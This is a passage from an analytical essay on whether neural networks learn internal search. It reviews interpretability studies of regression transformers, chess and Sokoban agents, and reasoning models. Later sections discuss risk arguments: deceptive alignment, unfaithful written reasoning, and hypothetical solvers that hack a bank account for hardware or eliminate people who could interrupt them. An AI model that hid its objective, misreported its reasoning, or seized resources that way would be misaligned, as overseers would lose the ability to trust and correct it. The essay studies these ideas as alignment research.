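The argument therefore equivocates, or at least has a gap where the meaning of "search" changes. The premises about training give reason to expect a network that works out answers for itself, by whatever method. But the definition of an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues' reason for attributing an objective to one, concern a network that looks through possible answers and ranks them. Wentworth was right that general problem solving is the relevant notion for the arguments about training, but it doesn't follow that it is the relevant notion for the rest of the argument.

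The version of the argument that best withstands objections is about general-purpose search and doesn't mention compactness. If developers train a network on varied problems that it can't solve by memorizing or interpolating, and give it enough computation for each answer, then training favors a general method of working out solutions. Written reasoning has made it much easier to provide enough computation. The argument is still informal. Daniel Murfet, commenting on Wentworth's essay, asked whether some general principle of Bayesian statistics implies that general-purpose search algorithms come to dominate, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

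A narrower version of the argument, that training produces systems that compare candidates, still holds for some problems. A direct method needs structure it can exploit, as dead-end filling needs a maze without loops, and it seems unlikely that one direct method could cover everything from debugging software to finding housing for 13 people. A general solver would probably have to try alternatives where it had no such structure to use. The arguments about training don't establish whether this would be a large or very small part of its work.

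## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for problem-solving procedures mostly in small networks trained on tasks with well-known algorithms, which lets them check whether a network does what one of those algorithms would do. The closest real counterpart to Vendrov's Gauss-Jordan example is a transformer that solves linear regression problems given to it as input.

### Regression problems in a prompt

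In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues used a set-up that many later experiments copied. Each input, or *prompt*, lists pairs of x and y that follow a linear rule and ends with a new x, for which the network has to supply y. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new x is 3, the answer is 6. Every prompt uses a different rule, and the parameters stay fixed after training, so the network has to work out each rule from the prompt. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

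In the main experiments, each x was a list of 20 numbers. Least squares, which an exact formula can compute, predicts perfectly once it has 20 noiseless examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

A lookup table of rules can't explain this. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on prompts made from only 10,000 different rules. Picking the best of those rules for each new problem would have given an error of around 0.5, but the network did about as well as before. The result doesn't show whether the network calculates its answer directly or improves a series of trial answers.

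### Comparing the network's answers with textbook methods

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a 16-layer transformer on problems with eight inputs and compared its predictions with those of several standard methods. These included averaging the nearest examples, one step of gradient descent, ordinary least squares, and *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty for large coefficients.

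The most informative prompts contain too few examples to determine the coefficients. Suppose the only example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5. The coefficients (1, 2) fit it exactly, and so do (5, 0). For a new input (1, 0), the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts 5. Least squares, as statisticians usually define it, chooses the smallest coefficients that fit, which are (1, 2) here. The transformer's predictions reliably matched this choice. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples, the predictions instead matched ridge regression with the statistically best penalty for that amount of noise.

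A single gradient step best described one-layer networks, though it did not describe them well. Ridge regression best described networks with two to four layers, and least squares best described those with eight or more.

The deep networks do not necessarily compute least squares directly, because several procedures reach the least-squares answer. In the example with one data point, gradient descent from (0, 0) can move only along the direction (1, 2), so it also ends at (1, 2). If it runs for long enough, it gives the same predictions as the exact formula, even on ambiguous prompts.

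Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked inside the networks too, using *probes*, small models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. The probes could recover the sum of each x multiplied by its y at around layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients at around layer 12. They did much worse on a control transformer trained on data where the rule never changed, which didn't need to infer the rule from the examples. The original network thus seems to summarize the examples before it solves for the coefficients. But the exact formula and gradient descent both use that sum, so finding it doesn't favor either.

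### One layer as one step of gradient descent

The case for gradient descent comes from how transformers work. An *attention* layer updates each item in the input by multiplying it with the other items to get weights, then taking a weighted sum of information from those items. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) removed the softmax, which turns the weights into positive proportions, and showed that the remaining layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error.

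Take the prompt with (1, 2), (2, 4) and a new x of 3. Starting from a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.3, gradient descent moves the slope to

0.3 × (1×2 + 2×4) / 2 = 1.5,

and so predicts 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. The attention layer multiplies the new x by each old x and uses the products to weight the old y values:

0.3 × (2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)) / 2 = 4.5.

The result is the same, although the layer never computes a slope.

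A network that can run an algorithm may not learn to run it, so von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers from random starting points and compared them with the hand-built version. The trained layers had the same loss as one gradient step, including on inputs of a different size from those in training. Networks with parameters partway between the trained and hand-built ones also had the same loss. This is unusually good evidence that the trained layers learned the algorithm, and the paper concludes that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for learned optimizers.

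That conclusion uses the term too broadly. A single step from a fixed starting point produces one answer, a weighted sum of the y values. The layer produces no alternative to compare it with and never calculates the squared error, so this is a reaction in Sourbut's scheme.

Deeper networks are better candidates. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. A rule that varied between sequences produced each item from the one before. A single layer without softmax again learned one step of gradient descent. In six-layer networks without softmax, replacing the 3,200 parameters of each attention unit with 16 numbers barely changed performance. From layer to layer, probes could more easily read both the next item in the sequence and a rescaled input that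 makes the remaining problem easier for gradient descent.

The same pattern appeared in ordinary transformers with softmax. A seven-layer network predicted about as well as seven steps of an algorithm that combines gradient descent with this rescaling. The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the network.

Von Oswald and colleagues also gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, .... Predictions improved with more examples but stayed worse than they could have been. They traced this to the early layers, which pair every item with the next one. That is correct for the training sequences, but in a regression prompt it also pairs y₁ with x₂ and y₂ with x₃, which are unrelated. With n examples, the network fits its rule to n real pairs and n − 1 false ones. This is a small,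 harmless example of the problem described in the 2019 paper, since the network's internal criterion suited its training but was wrong for the new task.

The 2023 paper uses "mesa-optimization" very broadly. It introduces a "mesa-layer" designed to compute the exact least-squares solution with a formula and update it as each example arrives, which is as direct a method as Gauss-Jordan elimination.

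Whether training produces even a one-step optimizer depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer network without softmax converges to implementing one step of gradient descent if the distribution of each sequence's starting point meets a certain condition. Recovering the rule that generated the sequence requires a stronger condition.

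Other readers thought the early work promised too much. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* complains that the 2022 paper's abstract had led the post's author to expect an explanation of how GPT learns from a few examples, which small regression networks don't provide.

### Following the answer from layer to layer

Different methods can reach the same answer at very different speeds. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this to test the gradient descent reading. They froze a trained 12-layer transformer and fitted a separate output stage to each layer to get a prediction from each. They then found which step of each candidate algorithm best matched each layer.

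The main rival to gradient descent was *iterative Newton*, which solves a regression problem without ever dividing. In the example, the slope is 5 divided by 2.5, where 5 is the average of x times y and 2.5 is the average of x squared. Iterative Newton starts with a guess m for 1/2.5 and repeatedly replaces it with 2m − 2.5m². Each replacement squares the remaining relative error, whereas each gradient step with a step size of 0.3 only divides it by 4. Starting from m = 0.3, the two methods make these predictions for x = 3:

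| Trial answer | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.906 | 5.977 |
| 4 | 5.977 | 5.9999 |

The third answer from Newton's method equals the fourth from gradient descent, and Newton's fourth equals gradient descent's eighth. So if a network's answer improves with each layer as fast as Newton's does with each step, the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network grows exponentially with the number of layers.

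Fu and colleagues found this pattern. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. They repeated the test on problems shaped like a long, narrow valley, where gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer solved them in 12 layers, with results close to those of 21 Newton iterations. The direction of the valley changed from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't have learned one fixed correction for it.

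This rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses Newton's method. BFGS, another fast method, fits about as well, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some method in this faster class. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but the trained network made faster progress per layer than that construction, so it must work differently.

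The layer-by-layer predictions also may not show that the network uses an iterative method. An iterative method would produce a series of improving predictions, but a direct calculation that assembles its answer in stages might produce a similar series. The network itself never uses a prediction from layer 5. The researchers fitted an output stage to extract one, much as Hestenes and Stiefel extracted a sequence of implicit estimates from elimination.

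### Reading the algorithm from the parameters

A network's parameters can provide stronger evidence than its predictions. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained transformers that had no softmax to fill in a missing block of a table of numbers. For example, if the rows are (2, 3) and (4, ?) and the second row must be a multiple of the first, the missing number is 6. Regression problems can also take this form.

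After training, Lutz and colleagues simplified the network step by step and checked that it still worked. One attention unit per layer did nearly as well as eight, and the important parameters reduced to about three numbers per layer. Every layer of the simplified network applied the same two-line update rule. The rule evens out the data, so that a long valley becomes rounder, and then makes a change that resembles a gradient step. It reproduced the original network's activations layer by layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. The same rule appeared in networks with restricted attention and in networks whose data was split between several simulated machines.

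The rule is closely related to iterative Newton. In the simplest case, it is also an update that von Oswald and colleagues had already found and described as an improved form of gradient descent. The dispute between the gradient descent and Newton readings is therefore partly about how to describe the same arithmetic.

A direct method has turned up as well. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, studied transformers with only two layers, which fit a line to 50 points. The exact prediction for a new input u is

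ȳ + (C / V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y, V is the variance of x, and C is the covariance of x and y. For the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 4), used earlier to illustrate regression, x̄ is 1, ȳ is about 2.33, V is about 0.67 and C is 1. The slope is therefore 1.5, and the prediction for u = 3 is about 5.33.

Attention without softmax can multiply and add but can't divide. Hagiwara therefore used *layer normalization*, a routine step that divides activations by their standard deviation. In the hand-built network, the first layer subtracts the averages and the second computes C and V. Hagiwara arranged the normalization so that it divides by V.

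Hagiwara then trained ten networks and checked whether their normalization step was dividing by something like V. The correlation between the divisor and V was above 0.9 in two networks and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the other eight. A closer analysis of the most accurate network, one of those two, showed that its output consisted almost entirely of the formula's three terms, with coefficients very close to 1, 1 and −1.

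That match is weak evidence of the network's method, because the training target was the least-squares answer itself, so any accurate network would show roughly the same coefficients. The division by V is better evidence. So is the network's depth, since it has only two layers and gradient descent needed four well-chosen steps to match its accuracy. But several of the other networks were nearly as accurate without clear signs of the division, so there must be other ways to solve the task. Hagiwara suggests that the small size may have forced the direct solution and that bigger networks might use gradient descent. An earlier paper by Hagiwara, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), found a similar mechanism but did not fully explain the trained network.

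*NLAFormer* (2025) describes a transformer trained to solve systems of linear equations, the problem Gauss-Jordan elimination solves. On 512 test systems, its successive answers closely followed those of the conjugate gradient method. This is weaker evidence about what networks learn without being shown, because training partly rewarded the network for imitating the method's intermediate steps. Giving more weight in training to reaching the solution made the network converge faster, up to a point.

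Logistic regression has no exact formula for its solution. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an iterative solution that uses a variant of gradient descent that rescales the length of each step.

### Outside the training range

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested whether ordinary transformers, like textbook algorithms, work as well on large numbers as on small ones. When they made the regression targets ten times larger than in training, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of about 100 million. The factor would be at most about 100 for any method whose answers scale with the targets, such as least squares or gradient descent starting from zero.

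Adding layers didn't help the way extra iterations of gradient descent would. Accuracy improved quickly at first but barely changed between 32 and 64 layers, and the best squared error was still about a million times larger than what gradient descent eventually reaches. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to softmax, because they proved that one layer of standard softmax attention can't exactly square a number. Hill, Eyre and Creager also tested transformers on unfamiliar prompts in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025), and argue that a transformer can match least squares on familiar prompts without having learned it.

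The clean algorithms therefore come mostly from simplified networks. Ordinary transformers seem to learn something that approximates a good algorithm over the range they trained on. This partly supports the prediction in the post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that transformers would contain "a messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like abilities. One reason for the prediction was that a transformer would need a separate copy of a repeated procedure in every layer. The networks of Lutz and colleagues had such copies, so the prediction fails for at least some networks without softmax.

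Commenters on the post disagreed about how much the regression experiments show. One noted that a 12-layer transformer had matched 5,000 steps of gradient descent on a harder, nonlinear task, and took this as good evidence that the network does something close to gradient descent. But 12 layers can't perform 5,000 ordinary steps, so if the network reaches the same answers, it must use a much faster method or one that only works on problems of this kind.

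None of the proposed mechanisms generates several answers and picks the best, so none is search in the narrow sense. In the looser sense that includes plain gradient descent, the deeper networks qualify if their layers hold a series of trial answers. Hagiwara's direct solution doesn't qualify in either sense.

The wide sense gives a different result. All these networks handle a whole class of problems, as elimination does, but the class is narrow, and for ordinary transformers it seems to end near the edge of the training data. Their criterion is also fixed. A new prompt changes which line the network finds, but no prompt can make it choose the line that minimizes the largest error instead.

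### What probes and interventions can establish

Planning is harder to study than regression because there is seldom a formula to compare with, so researchers depend more on probes, which can be misleading. *Searching for Search* discusses a study in which probes trained on AlphaZero's activations could predict concepts such as "king safety". Such a probe may instead be detecting something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. Even if the activations do contain information about king safety, the network might not use it, or might use it for something else.

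The usual remedy is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. If it does, the network uses those activations, but it is hard to change one thing at a time. An experimenter who wanted a chess network to treat its king as safe would probably also change how the network represents many related features of the position.

A more basic limitation of negative results is that an experiment tests for only one form of search. If a network chose its move by comparing threats, a probe that looks for a list of candidate moves would find nothing, even though the network was comparing alternatives. The experiment would rule out only a list of moves in a format that this type of probe can read.

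A broader definition wouldn't solve this. *Searching for Searching for Search* tries to define search broadly enough to cover random trial and error, gradient descent and binary search, among others. Under its definition, search is a process that starts with sets of options, repeatedly produces new sets from them, and finally chooses one action. The author calls this definition "useless" for examining a network because so much would fit it.

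The post suggests looking for smaller steps instead, such as generating, evaluating, comparing or eliminating options. These are easier to define but not always distinct. For instance, merging two options has the same effect as modifying one and eliminating the other. The author also warns that a network could contain a search process without any consistent objective, so finding the search might not reveal the network's goal.

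### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-known study of planning in a transformer is Jenner and colleagues' *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They examined Leela's policy network without tree search. To make look-ahead likely, they used tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

Call the moves in that line 1, 2 and 3, where 1 and 3 are the network's own and 2 is the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues had three kinds of evidence that the network represents move 3 when it chooses move 1:

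- Interfering with the activations for the square where move 3 ends reduced the network's preference for the correct move 1 unusually strongly.
- Some attention units passed information from the square of move 3 to the square of move 1, which is backward along the line of play.
- A simple probe could predict the best move 3 with 92% accuracy.

The three results together are much more convincing than the probe alone. Interference shows that the square matters to the output, and the attention units suggest how. Other reasons a square might be important, such as a vulnerable piece standing on it, wouldn't easily explain all three results.

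A network could represent one good line of play without comparing it with others, just as a very experienced player may see the winning sequence at once without considering another. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) is more relevant to the narrow sense of search because it reports evidence that the network considers more than one possible continuation. It also extends the look-ahead finding to moves 5 and 7. Probe accuracy falls with distance and is quite low for move 7, though better than for a control network with random parameters.

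The same study found that the type of puzzle strongly affects which future squares matter, and that the most important attention unit in one set of puzzles plays a smaller part in others. This looks more like several specialized ways of looking ahead than a single tree search applied to every position.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move seems to emerge partway through the network's layers and then disappear. It repeated the earlier interference tests to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions or been overridden, and concluded that learned preferences about moves override it. The criterion behind the look-ahead therefore doesn't determine the output in these positions, which matters for Hubinger's argument that the criterion a search uses becomes an objective "of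 sorts".

The network probably combines some comparison of candidate moves with a lot of recognition. It doesn't do general-purpose search, because it has no input for any goal other than winning at chess.

### Competing plans in Sokoban

The evidence for candidate comparison is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained a network to play it by rewarding success, without giving it a model of the game or any planning code. The network is recurrent and runs several times before each move.

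In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Together, these predictions form a map of the network's plan. The plan improved as the network ran for longer. When the researchers altered the activations to represent another plan, the network tended to carry out the new one, so it uses the representations the probes found. Bush and colleagues compared the network's procedure to a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

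In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism from the parameters of a similar network. Separate groups of activations represent movement in each direction, and learned filters extend a path one square at a time. When two paths compete, the strength of their activations acts like a score, so the stronger path survives and the weaker one fades. A path that runs into an obstacle also weakens, so the network can back out of it.

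This meets the narrow definition of search better than anything found in the regression networks, because the network chooses among alternatives based on something like scores. It also has a counterpart to the partial routes of A*. But the scores are spread across the network, which keeps separate plans for different boxes and layers, and it has no single score for a complete solution.

In the wide sense, the network is general over Sokoban levels and not much else. An earlier paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), showed that with some modification the network could solve levels larger than it was designed for. They also found that it sometimes walks in circles before a difficult stretch, which gives it more time to compute. Experimenters can change its route by altering its activations, but nobody has shown that it can be given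 a different goal.

### Trees and rhymes

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) studies a problem that seems to require search. A small transformer is given a list of connections in a branching tree and has to find the path from the root to a particular end point. Suppose 1 leads to 2 and 3, 2 leads to 4 and 5, and the goal is 5. Someone starting from 1 has to choose between 2 and 3, and may have to turn back.

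The network mostly works backward from the goal. It starts at 5, finds its parent, 2, and then finds 2's parent, 1, moving up one connection per layer. Every point in a tree has at most one parent, so this *backward chaining* never involves a choice. Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by intervening on the network's activations. When a path is too long to climb in the available layers, the network also builds partial chains from other points in parallel and joins them.

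Backward chaining is a learned counterpart of dead-end filling in mazes. It uses a structural fact about trees to solve every tree of a suitable size without comparing candidates. A researcher who tested this network only for a search that tries and abandons branches would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the network had memorized its answers.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a form of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its internal features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

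The model therefore had two candidate endings available at once, and the one it selected affected the words that came before it. That is evidence against putting all text generators in the same class as Sourbut's poet who never considers a second line. It is less certain that the model *evaluated* the two words. "Rabbit" may have had the stronger association with the first line, which mentioned a carrot. An image classifier also has several categories active at once and outputs the strongest. The case for search would be stronger if the model had worked out what each ending would require of the rest of the line before selecting one.

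### Search in written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text can show it comparing candidate answers. For example, if asked to make 19 from 3, 5 and 8, a model might write that 8 + 5 + 3 is 16, reject that candidate because it is too low, and then try 8 × 3 − 5.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used puzzles of this kind to study what makes reinforcement learning effective. They trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, and Qwen improved much more. Its reasoning already included checking and backtracking, which Llama's mostly lacked. When Llama was first trained on examples that showed these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen, even if the examples reached wrong answers. The improvement therefore depended on the habit of trying and checking rather than on seeing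 correct solutions. This is fairly direct evidence that training can reinforce candidate comparison when the model already does some of it.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, found that reasoning models often abandoned promising approaches too early on hard mathematics problems. Discouraging the words that signal a change of approach made the models more accurate. If search were measured only by counting alternatives in the text, the less accurate version would have seemed more search-like.

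A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. A model could similarly write out a comparison of four options when something it never mentioned had already determined its choice.

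One way to check whether a model uses its written reasoning is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which is the same idea as interfering with activations. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the text short or inserting mistakes. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. The written steps are probably most reliable as evidence when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without them, because it then has to get the intermediate results from the text.

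Reasoning models also come closer to general-purpose search than any of the small networks do. A user can give the same model a scheduling problem, a proof or a program to debug, and the goal is part of the input. But the model's written reasoning shows only the steps it takes across tokens. Each token comes from a pass through the network that may itself involve look-ahead, a direct calculation or recall. If a model writes down a single plan and carries it out successfully, a reader can't tell from the text whether it compared that plan with others before writing the first word.

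## Which properties make a learned solver dangerous

A network that searches could still be harmless. The risk argument also depends on the network having an objective of its own, and on that objective differing from the intended one in a way that matters. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a network coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither sufficient nor necessary for this.

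If search isn't sufficient to make a network dangerous, researchers could find it in a network and have little reason to worry. Ruling out search wouldn't show that the network is safe unless search is necessary for danger.

### Solving a problem and steering the world

Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) distinguishes two ways people in AI safety use the word. In the first sense, an optimizer is something that runs an algorithm to solve an optimization problem, as a linear program solver does. In the second, it is something that reliably pushes its surroundings in particular directions, as people do.

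Neither sense implies the other. Suppose someone connects a linear program solver to a video game, so that its outputs become button presses. There is no reason to expect those presses to push the game toward anything. A simple learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation would come to push the game in a consistent direction, but Skalse doesn't count it as running an optimization algorithm. (Such an agent usually picks the action with the highest stored value, so it does compare scores, but it doesn't work out where the actions lead.)

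Skalse also imagines one computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly, and another that solves linear programs and tries to prevent people from turning it off while it works. The second is worrying in a way that the first is not, even if the first solves linear programs better. Demski thought this was pretty much the distinction between selection and control.

Hubinger agreed with the distinction, but replied that solving is enough for one kind of failure, because "every search procedure has an objective". If that objective is wrong, a system may stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal, as the maze agent does when it heads for red objects. The 2019 paper calls this *pseudo-alignment*. Hubinger thought steering was probably necessary only for *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable model with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right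 one.

Hubinger's reply seems right about objectives, but it doesn't show what makes a solver dangerous. Suppose the drivers on the four-town map want the fastest route, while A* minimizes distance. If the road from B to G is a slow dirt track, A* will still return S-A-B-G. Its explicit objective is wrong, but the only result is a bad suggestion.

### Whether a solver can start steering

Skalse mainly criticized an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software that plans how to conduct its own search for a solution. Its plan might begin with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who could interrupt the search. Skalse thought the argument doesn't explain why software that solves a problem would also try to steer the world. A system can run a powerful optimization algorithm without choosing its outputs for their effects on the world.

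Steering means systematically bringing about a particular state of the surroundings, which a brute-force solver does not do. One commenter argued that every solver already steers, because computation physically rearranges the matter in a computer. But a physical effect is not enough to count as steering, since a running computer also warms the room.

Another commenter had a better argument, which concerns a solver that chooses which program to run next. Suppose it has two options:

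- Program A needs ten hours on the present computer.
- Program B spends an hour hacking a bank account and buying faster hardware, then needs two hours.

If the solver ranks programs by when they will actually finish, it picks B. If it ranks them with a fixed formula that estimates running time from the program alone, as in complexity theory, B gets no advantage. The commenter accepted that such a formula would remove the problem. Skalse replied that the outcome depends on the design, and that the optimization algorithm inside a very intelligent system may not have access to the whole system's information about the world.

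These positions are compatible. A solver can start steering if its scores depend on what happens in the world and it can predict those events well enough to find options like B. Comparing candidates isn't enough to meet either condition, and making a linear program solver faster doesn't bring it closer to meeting them.

Hubinger suggested a different route, in which training changes the solver from the outside. A solver generally won't turn itself into something that steers, but a network might be a solver early in training and steer later. This is more plausible for neural networks than Bostrom's scenario. Developers now commonly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever gets results.

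### How coherent the objective is

The 2019 footnote is about *coherent* objectives. A system that pursued a different aim each time it ran might cause accidents, but it wouldn't work steadily toward an outcome nobody wants.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias and a variance of 4. Both models are always off by 2, but only the first looks as if it is aiming at the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, and used versions of it suited to multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and other tests.

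For all the leading models tested, this share was higher on questions that took more reasoning and tasks that took more actions. It was also higher when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a given question, although the model's accuracy was about the same. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

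One of their experiments comes close to building a learned optimizer on purpose. They trained transformers to imitate an algorithm minimizing a quadratic function whose largest curvature was 50 times its smallest. The networks learned to predict each step as a string of digits, then had to continue from their own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it through a long sequence of steps.

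This is some evidence that learning to act like an optimizer doesn't automatically bring coherence. But a rising share of error due to variance can be misleading, because a larger network can be less coherent by this measure and still be more accurate and more consistent. Suppose a smaller network has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, and a larger one reduces these to 0.25 and 1. The error falls from 8 to 1.25, while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%.

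The experiments also mostly used tasks with a known right answer, similar to what the models had trained on. The risk argument is about situations where two objectives that agreed in training lead to different actions, such as a maze with blue doors. A model could be right on average in every familiar maze and still consistently go to the wrong place in that one.

### Steering without comparing candidates

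The other half of the footnote is about whether a system needs search at all. Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, proposed a definition of an *optimizing system* that doesn't mention search. Under this definition, the system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it.

A heated room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees meets this definition, since it warms to 20 whether it starts at 5 or 15, and returns to 20 after someone opens a window. Gradient descent on the quadratic used earlier also meets it, because the algorithm still heads for the same minimum if someone moves the current point partway through. Gauss-Jordan elimination does not, because changing a coefficient partway through usually makes the answer wrong.

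Flint's definition depends only on behavior, but it excludes a brick, which stays wherever someone puts it. It does include a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, so a system can meet the definition without being dangerous. The definition is useful here because it shows that a system can push reliably toward an outcome without representing it or considering alternatives. The argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* doesn't rule out such systems.

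Wentworth drew a different distinction, between search in a *map* and search in the *territory*. In one example, the task is to find the rock in a pile that comes closest to a 500-gram reference weight without going over. Someone searching in the territory could use a balance to test the rocks one at a time against the reference weight and the best rock so far. Someone searching in a map could weigh every rock once, enter the results in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons on the numbers.

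If the rocks weigh 430, 480 and 520 grams, both people pick the 480-gram rock. But the spreadsheet can also answer other questions, such as which rock is heaviest or which two weigh 910 grams together. It takes more work at first but saves work when new goals come along. It also adds sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale or a mislabeled rock, and it can't help find the prettiest rock.

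The map probably matters more to the risk argument than the comparing does. It lets a system pursue goals that nobody specified when the map was made, which is much of what Wentworth wants from general-purpose search. It also lets a system reject a bad plan without trying it, which matters because actions in the world often can't be undone. Hägele and colleagues give this as a reason why an AI agent can't simply average many attempts to cancel out its random errors.

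### Harm without search

Matthew Barnett, in *Malign generalization without internal search*, describes an agent that could fail much as the maze agent does while following a short list of rules. It controls a lunar lander. In training the landing pad is always red, although what really makes something a landing pad is that it lies between two flags. The agent learns roughly this:

- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
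- If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right at 45%.
- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

On a moon with blue landing pads and a red crater, the agent flies competently into the crater. It does this without generating or comparing plans. Barnett thought that calling the agent mistaken about where the pad is treats it too much like a person, since it correctly located the red ground. Barnett thought we could equally well describe it as having goals that conflict with ours.

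The lander is a thought experiment, but real systems have failed in similar ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was supposed to reach, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. The classifier is a particularly clear case because image classifiers generally aren't optimizers in the 2019 sense.

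Hubinger granted that simple agents could fail this way, but doubted that such examples scale up. He thought a system probably needs optimization to become capable enough, in enough situations, to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about that. Barnett answered that the rules could call on very powerful subroutines, for example to prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines would search, but the failure could still come from the outer rules that control when they are used.

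To Hubinger, that sounded like ordinary optimization with an objective that changes from case to case. Barnett replied with the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent an objective that this person maximizes, but stating the instructions is simpler. A tool that inspects a network for one well-defined objective might miss a long, nested set of rules. Hubinger thought a fixed list of cases would be easy enough to interpret. He was more concerned about agents whose objectives change in response to their own optimization, as people's seem to.

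Barnett's example shows that a system can have a wrong aim without using search. It is less convincing about serious danger, because much of the more capable version's ability comes from subroutines that do search. Search in the narrow sense may therefore be unnecessary for the failure but still help make it large. A direct solver could supply some of the same ability without comparing anything.

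In the comments on Barnett's earlier post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, one writer suggested dropping internal search from the definition and treating a network as having goals whenever that helps predict its behavior, whatever is going on inside. Another wanted to keep talking about goals while also paying attention to observable failures. Both proposals cover the lander, but neither specifies a mechanism, which could help researchers predict what a network will do in new situations.

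### Five properties in one word

Much of this disagreement arises because "search" suggests several properties at once, and they can occur separately:

- an *explicit objective*, meaning a stored criterion that the system uses to tell better answers from worse ones;
- a *model of the world*, which lets the system work out what its actions would lead to;
- *generality*, the ability to handle a broad class of problems or goals;
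- *evaluation of alternatives*, which is candidate comparison;
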